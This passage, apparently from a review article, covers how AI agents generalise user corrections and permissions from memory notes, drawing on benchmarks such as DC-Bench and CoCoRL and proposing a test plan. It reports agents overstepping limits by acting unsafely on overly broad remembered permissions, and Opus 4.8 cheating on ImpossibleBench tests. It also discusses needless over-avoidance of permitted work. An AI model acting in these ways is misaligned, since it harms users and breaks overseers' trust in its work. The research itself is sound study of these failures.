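The permission came from coding chores but affected everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, just as much. The user had objected only to questions, yet agents with notes also skipped safety checks they could have run by themselves. A request to "prioritize speed here" had a similar effect. Only 32 of the 575 notes that followed such requests limited the priority to the task at hand.

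### Broad notes and broad readings

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Let $H$ be the original conversation and $m$ the agent's memory of it. They write $\text{sc}(H)$ for the situations in which the lesson from the conversation is justified, and $\text{sc}(m)$ for the situations the memory covers as worded. The agent has written too broad a note if the note covers situations that the conversation does not justify:

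$$\text{sc}(m)\setminus \text{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

The agent may also *read* a memory too broadly, by acting on it in a situation outside $\text{sc}(m)$.

In a simple example, acting without asking is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful everywhere else. The agent could record "act without asking, in $c_0$" or just "act without asking". If it follows its notes exactly, the first note never causes harm, but the second does whenever the context is not $c_0$. If 30 percent of later tasks fall outside $c_0$, an agent with the second note causes harm in 30 percent of them, even though the action it remembered was correct at the time.

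Most of the notes in the experiment were too broad. A language model rated 599 of them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93.0 percent of the notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Unsafe actions were almost as common with notes at the three narrowest levels (79 percent) as with notes at the broadest (86 percent). Transcripts keep the original scope exactly, so any harm they cause must come from how the agent reads them. They raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10 and 60 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Liang and colleagues don't yet know why agents generalise so much from an accurate record.

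The newer Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 did much better with permissions, but Opus 4.8 did badly in another experiment. Agents first spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests and wrote notes about it. They then worked on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. With its notes, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74 percent of runs, up from 29 percent without them. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18 to 19 percent.

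These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose later tasks that the earlier permission or procedure did not cover. The agents also received one relevant-looking note automatically, while a deployed agent may have to choose from hundreds.

Memory systems usually retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the current request, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, point out that a similar note may still be inappropriate. In their tests, a true note about someone's everyday impatience could change the settings an agent chose for a professional task. Such failures rose from 5.1 percent without memory to over 50 percent with it. Their filter, MemGate, compares each retrieved note with the task and weakens the parts that don't fit before the model sees them. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, notes from one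 area of life wrongly influenced another 27.0 percent of the time without MemGate and 3.5 percent with it, and the agent was no worse at using relevant notes.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the agent's notes should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the software around the agent should ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. This check seems more dependable than the notes because it works even if the agent misreads them. It brings back some of the questions the user wanted to stop, but only when a mistake would be hard to repair.

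### Corrections that don't carry far enough

Agents can also fail to apply a correction where they should. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) introduces DC-Bench, a set of 71 scenarios in which an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. A user corrects the agent's work on one company, Acme, and the agent then does similar work on another, Beta. The agent might have to use a particular revenue measure only for large clients, or consult its sources in a certain order.

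The paper's own system, forge_dc, rewrites each series of corrections as a short rule. It links the rule to the step just before the original mistake and shows it to the agent only when later work reaches a similar step. The table compares forge_dc with an agent that has no memory, one that retrieves passages from old conversations, and Memp, an existing system that learns procedures.

| Average compliance | No memory | Old passages | Memp | forge_dc |
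|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a rule only under its conditions (12 scenarios) | 8% | 53% | 40% | 95% |
| Keeping a rule within its scope (8) | 50% | 65% | 45% | 96% |
| Handling exceptions (3) | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Deciding how far to generalise (3) | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All 71 scenarios | 10% | 55% | 49% | 95% |

An agent with no memory scores 67 percent on exceptions because it passes two of the three scenarios without changing its behavior. Memory can make an agent worse. In one scenario that tested for unwanted transfer, the agent without memory passed every time, while three of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's earlier systems failed every time. They recommend comparing any memory system with an agent that has none, which is worth doing for side-effect norms too.

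The scores warrant caution because Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the benchmark, the scoring rules and the winning system, and adapted the rival systems that learn procedures. Three scenarios are also too few to show that a system handles exceptions well. Most of the corrections concern how to do office work rather than what to leave alone.

One of their findings complicates the advice to record a user's reasons. When they added a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly, apparently because the model sometimes evaluated the reason and overrode the rule. It may be better to use a reason, such as the need to trace crashes, to decide a rule's scope, and then give the agent only the rule. But the agent will then follow a badly scoped rule as closely as a well-scoped one, as the agents with broad permission notes did.

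### When the robot lacks the right feature

A language model can represent almost any scope a person can describe, but a robot with a fixed list of features may have no way to represent the right one. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that carries coffee over a laptop until someone pushes the arm to one side. If the robot has no feature for its distance from the laptop, it will attribute the push to some feature it does have. If the push also lowered the cup, for instance, the robot may learn to carry coffee lower and keep carrying it over laptops.

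The robot can detect this problem by asking how well its known features explain the push. It works out the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, $u$. Its confidence in its explanation is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

where $k$ is the number of directions in which a person can push and $\lambda$ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose the actual push had a strength of 5. If a push of 4.9 would have been enough to lower the cup that far, the difference in squares is about 1 and the person probably did want the cup lower. If a push of 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24 and the confidence is about 24 times smaller. The person must have had some other reason to push so hard, so the robot hardly changes its weights.

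When a robot has low confidence that its features explain a person's push, it may lack the relevant feature, or it may have learned the feature in only one place. For example, it might have learned to avoid a region of the table because a laptop was there during training. If the laptop moves, the feature still covers the old region. The robot can test for this by shifting both its original route and the corrected one to where the laptop used to be, then checking whether any feature now explains the push.

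In the simulated test, neither of the robot's two features changed when someone pushed the robot away from the laptop's new position. After the shift, the total for the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot concluded that the first feature belonged to the laptop and moved that feature to the new position. If no feature had explained the push, the robot would have asked the person to demonstrate a new one. A robot that couldn't distinguish a moved feature from a missing one might learn a separate feature for every place a laptop has stood, and some of these would match later corrections by chance.

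Lourenço and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated arm with two objects. The method assumes that each push corrects one feature, and it can't yet distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy push. Still, it is better for a robot to detect that it can't interpret a correction than to learn the wrong norm with confidence.

### New goals and new surroundings

Even with the right features, a learned norm may fail when the task changes. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, using a method called CoCoRL. It learns from people who have different goals but respect the same limits, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's goal.

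It relies on the fact that if two ways of driving both stay within a set of limits on average totals, any mixture of them does too. Let $f(\pi_i)$ be the feature totals for the $i$-th safe driver. The agent may then use any policy $\pi$ whose totals are a weighted average of those it has seen:

$$f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i f(\pi_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Suppose one driver scores 2 for closeness to other cars and 6 for speed, and another scores 6 and 2. A policy that scores 4 on both is allowed because it lies halfway between them. A policy that scores 6 on both is not allowed, even though each driver reached 6 on one measure, because nobody has shown that the combination is safe.

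In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then had to go straight on. In another test, it learned among very defensive drivers, then drove among very aggressive ones. It stayed within the limits in both tests. Methods that learned a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. These violations were more common when the goal changed, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward. Another method, which chose the most suitable policy from those it had seen, performed badly at going straight on and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

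CoCoRL is safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when it could not find an allowed plan, it stopped before the junction and stayed there. It also assumes that every demonstration is safe, that someone has supplied the right features, and that the limits stay the same across settings. An owner's reactions could help with the first assumption, since a run that she watched from start to finish without objecting is some evidence of safe behaviour. The third assumption fails if, for example, a lower speed is appropriate outside a school, because safe driving elsewhere will not reveal this.

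### Learning from how people treat others

An agent can avoid causing some kinds of harm by learning from reactions to other agents. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, using groups of simulated agents that could punish one another.

In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, which grow faster when one colour dominates. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Each agent sees every punishment in the group and learns to predict which behaviour the group will punish. It then gains points for punishing behaviour it predicts the group would punish, and loses points for punishing other behaviour. Groups that learned this way were better at agreeing on a colour and collected more reward, even after subtracting the harm from punishments. But some groups settled on blue, which nobody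 preferred, so a group's pooled disapproval may not reflect what its members want.

In a second game, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without the predictor, but worse than agents with access to every punishment. The researchers also had to stop the predictor from learning after a while, or the benefits faded. They could not establish why, but it may be that once a punished behaviour disappears, the agents see no more examples of it and forget that the group disapproves. The same could happen with side effects. If agents stop deleting logs, complaints about deleted logs also stop, and a system that learns mainly from recent data may start deleting them again.

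These agents also counted it as approval whenever someone had a chance to punish an action and didn't, so they would mistake inattention for consent.

One way to use other people's reactions is as a starting estimate that a person's own reactions can override. Suppose 80 percent of households object when a cleaning robot enters a bedroom, and a robot in a new home treats this as equivalent to four observations: 3.2 objections and 0.8 acceptances. If the new owners watch it enter three times and don't mind, its estimate that they object falls to

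$$\frac{3.2}{4+3}\approx 0.46$$

The robot is cautious at first but doesn't impose other families' habits on this one for long.

How much weight a robot should give to other people's reactions depends on the norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes norms as behaviour supported by a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval. Some conventions hold among strangers across a whole society, while others exist only within one family and depend on its history. A robot can learn from other homes that it shouldn't open visitors' letters, but it has to learn who may move a particular mug from the family it serves.

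Leibo and colleagues also argue that language models have already learned many of the shared norms. For example, nobody has to write into a reward function that a stray phone is more likely than a sweet wrapper to belong to someone. Their claim that such systems' failures don't look like indifference to side effects is too optimistic, given the coding agents that went beyond harmless requests before anyone had reacted.

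General knowledge also has limits because norms can be arbitrary. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, point out that different societies have different, even opposite, norms that work equally well, and that norms can change quickly. An agent can't derive such norms from the harm an action causes. Some norms are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A library of written rules will miss these, but an agent might learn them from examples of how people react, such as by stepping back.

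### When people disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben share a project folder. Ana wants old logs deleted to save space, and Ben needs them for an audit. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system would keep both rules and choose between them each time. It gives priority to the rule of whoever is using the agent, then to the rule that the most corrections support. If there is no majority, it applies neither.

Following the rule of whoever gives the instruction works well for preferences about that person's own reports, but poorly for side effects, because the person giving the instruction isn't the one harmed. If Ana asks the agent to tidy the folder, the agent follows her rule and Ben loses his logs. Counting corrections has a similar flaw, because three people who would each like a little more disk space could outvote one who would fail an audit. Applying neither rule isn't necessarily safe either, since the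 agent might delete the logs anyway.

More data about Ana and Ben would make their disagreement clearer but wouldn't resolve it. The agent first needs to know whom a change affects. It can then look for an action that everyone could accept, such as moving the logs to cheaper storage. If there isn't one, it should leave the logs in place and ask whoever is responsible for the folder. Leibo and colleagues argue more generally that societies rely on accepted ways of settling disputes rather than on values everyone shares. An agent that works for several people needs something similar.

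### A test plan

Existing benchmarks each cover only part of the problem. Opus 4.7 without memory acted unsafely in under 1 percent of the high-stakes tasks in *The Memory Trap*, but complied with only 10 percent of the corrections in DC-Bench. An agent can pass a test of overreach even if it ignores everything people tell it and would therefore fail a test of learning.

A fuller test would begin with real or simulated users reacting to an agent's side effects. The tester would then freeze what the agent has learned, as in the later tests of TellOnce, and give the agent new tasks with no further corrections. Otherwise, the agent could cause harm in a new task, learn from a second complaint and do well on the remaining tasks. Before the new tasks begin, the users who complained should say which changes they would mind in each one, because other people may disagree about what counts as harm.

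The tester would then measure four things:

- **Repeated harm:** how often the agent causes the same side effect again in the same circumstances.
- **Harm in related cases:** how often it causes a different side effect that the user would mind for the same reason.
- **Needless avoidance:** how often it refuses to make, or asks about, a change the user would have been happy with.
- **Task performance:** how many ordinary tasks it completes, compared with an agent that has learned nothing.

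For the complaint about old logs, related cases might include crash reports in another folder, and needless avoidance might mean keeping old duplicates that the user expected the agent to delete. The results could look like this, though all the numbers are invented.

| | No memory | "Keep these logs" | "Delete nothing unless asked" | "Keep records that help trace crashes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated harm | 40% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
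| Harm in related cases | 40% | 38% | 0% | 10% |
| Needless avoidance | 5% | 5% | 95% | 12% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 90% | 90% | 65% | 88% |

The agent that learned to keep these logs would pass a test that only repeated the original situation, but it handles a crash report hardly better than an agent with no memory. The agent that deletes nothing causes no harm but is almost useless for tidying.

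A single score would hide these differences, and the ranking would depend on how bad the harm is. Suppose that of 100 tidying tasks, 10 repeat the original situation, 10 are related cases, and 80 involve only files the user is happy to lose. Each needless avoidance takes the user 2 minutes. The table shows the total time lost, excluding ordinary tasks.

| Time to repair each harm | No memory | "Keep these logs" | "Delete nothing unless asked" | "Keep records that help trace crashes" |
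|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 488 min | 248 min | 152 min | 103 min |
| 5 minutes | 48 min | 28 min | 152 min | 26 min |

When harm is serious, deleting nothing is the second-best policy. When harm is easy to repair, it is by far the worst.

The tester should change one aspect of the setting at a time: the project, the person, the stakes, or the tools the agent can use. If they all change at once and the agent fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure. Some test users should grant permissions rather than complain, so that the later tasks include both chores the agent should stop asking about and payments it should still ask about. The tester should also run the same tasks with the agent's memory removed, since some of the harm may have nothing to do with what it learned.

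Finally, the test needs enough tasks to show that the harm is acceptably rare. If an agent causes no harm in 50 tasks, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6 percent, because an agent with that rate would complete 50 tasks without harm about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that an agent destroys irreplaceable files less than once in 1,000 tasks would take about 3,000 tasks without a loss.
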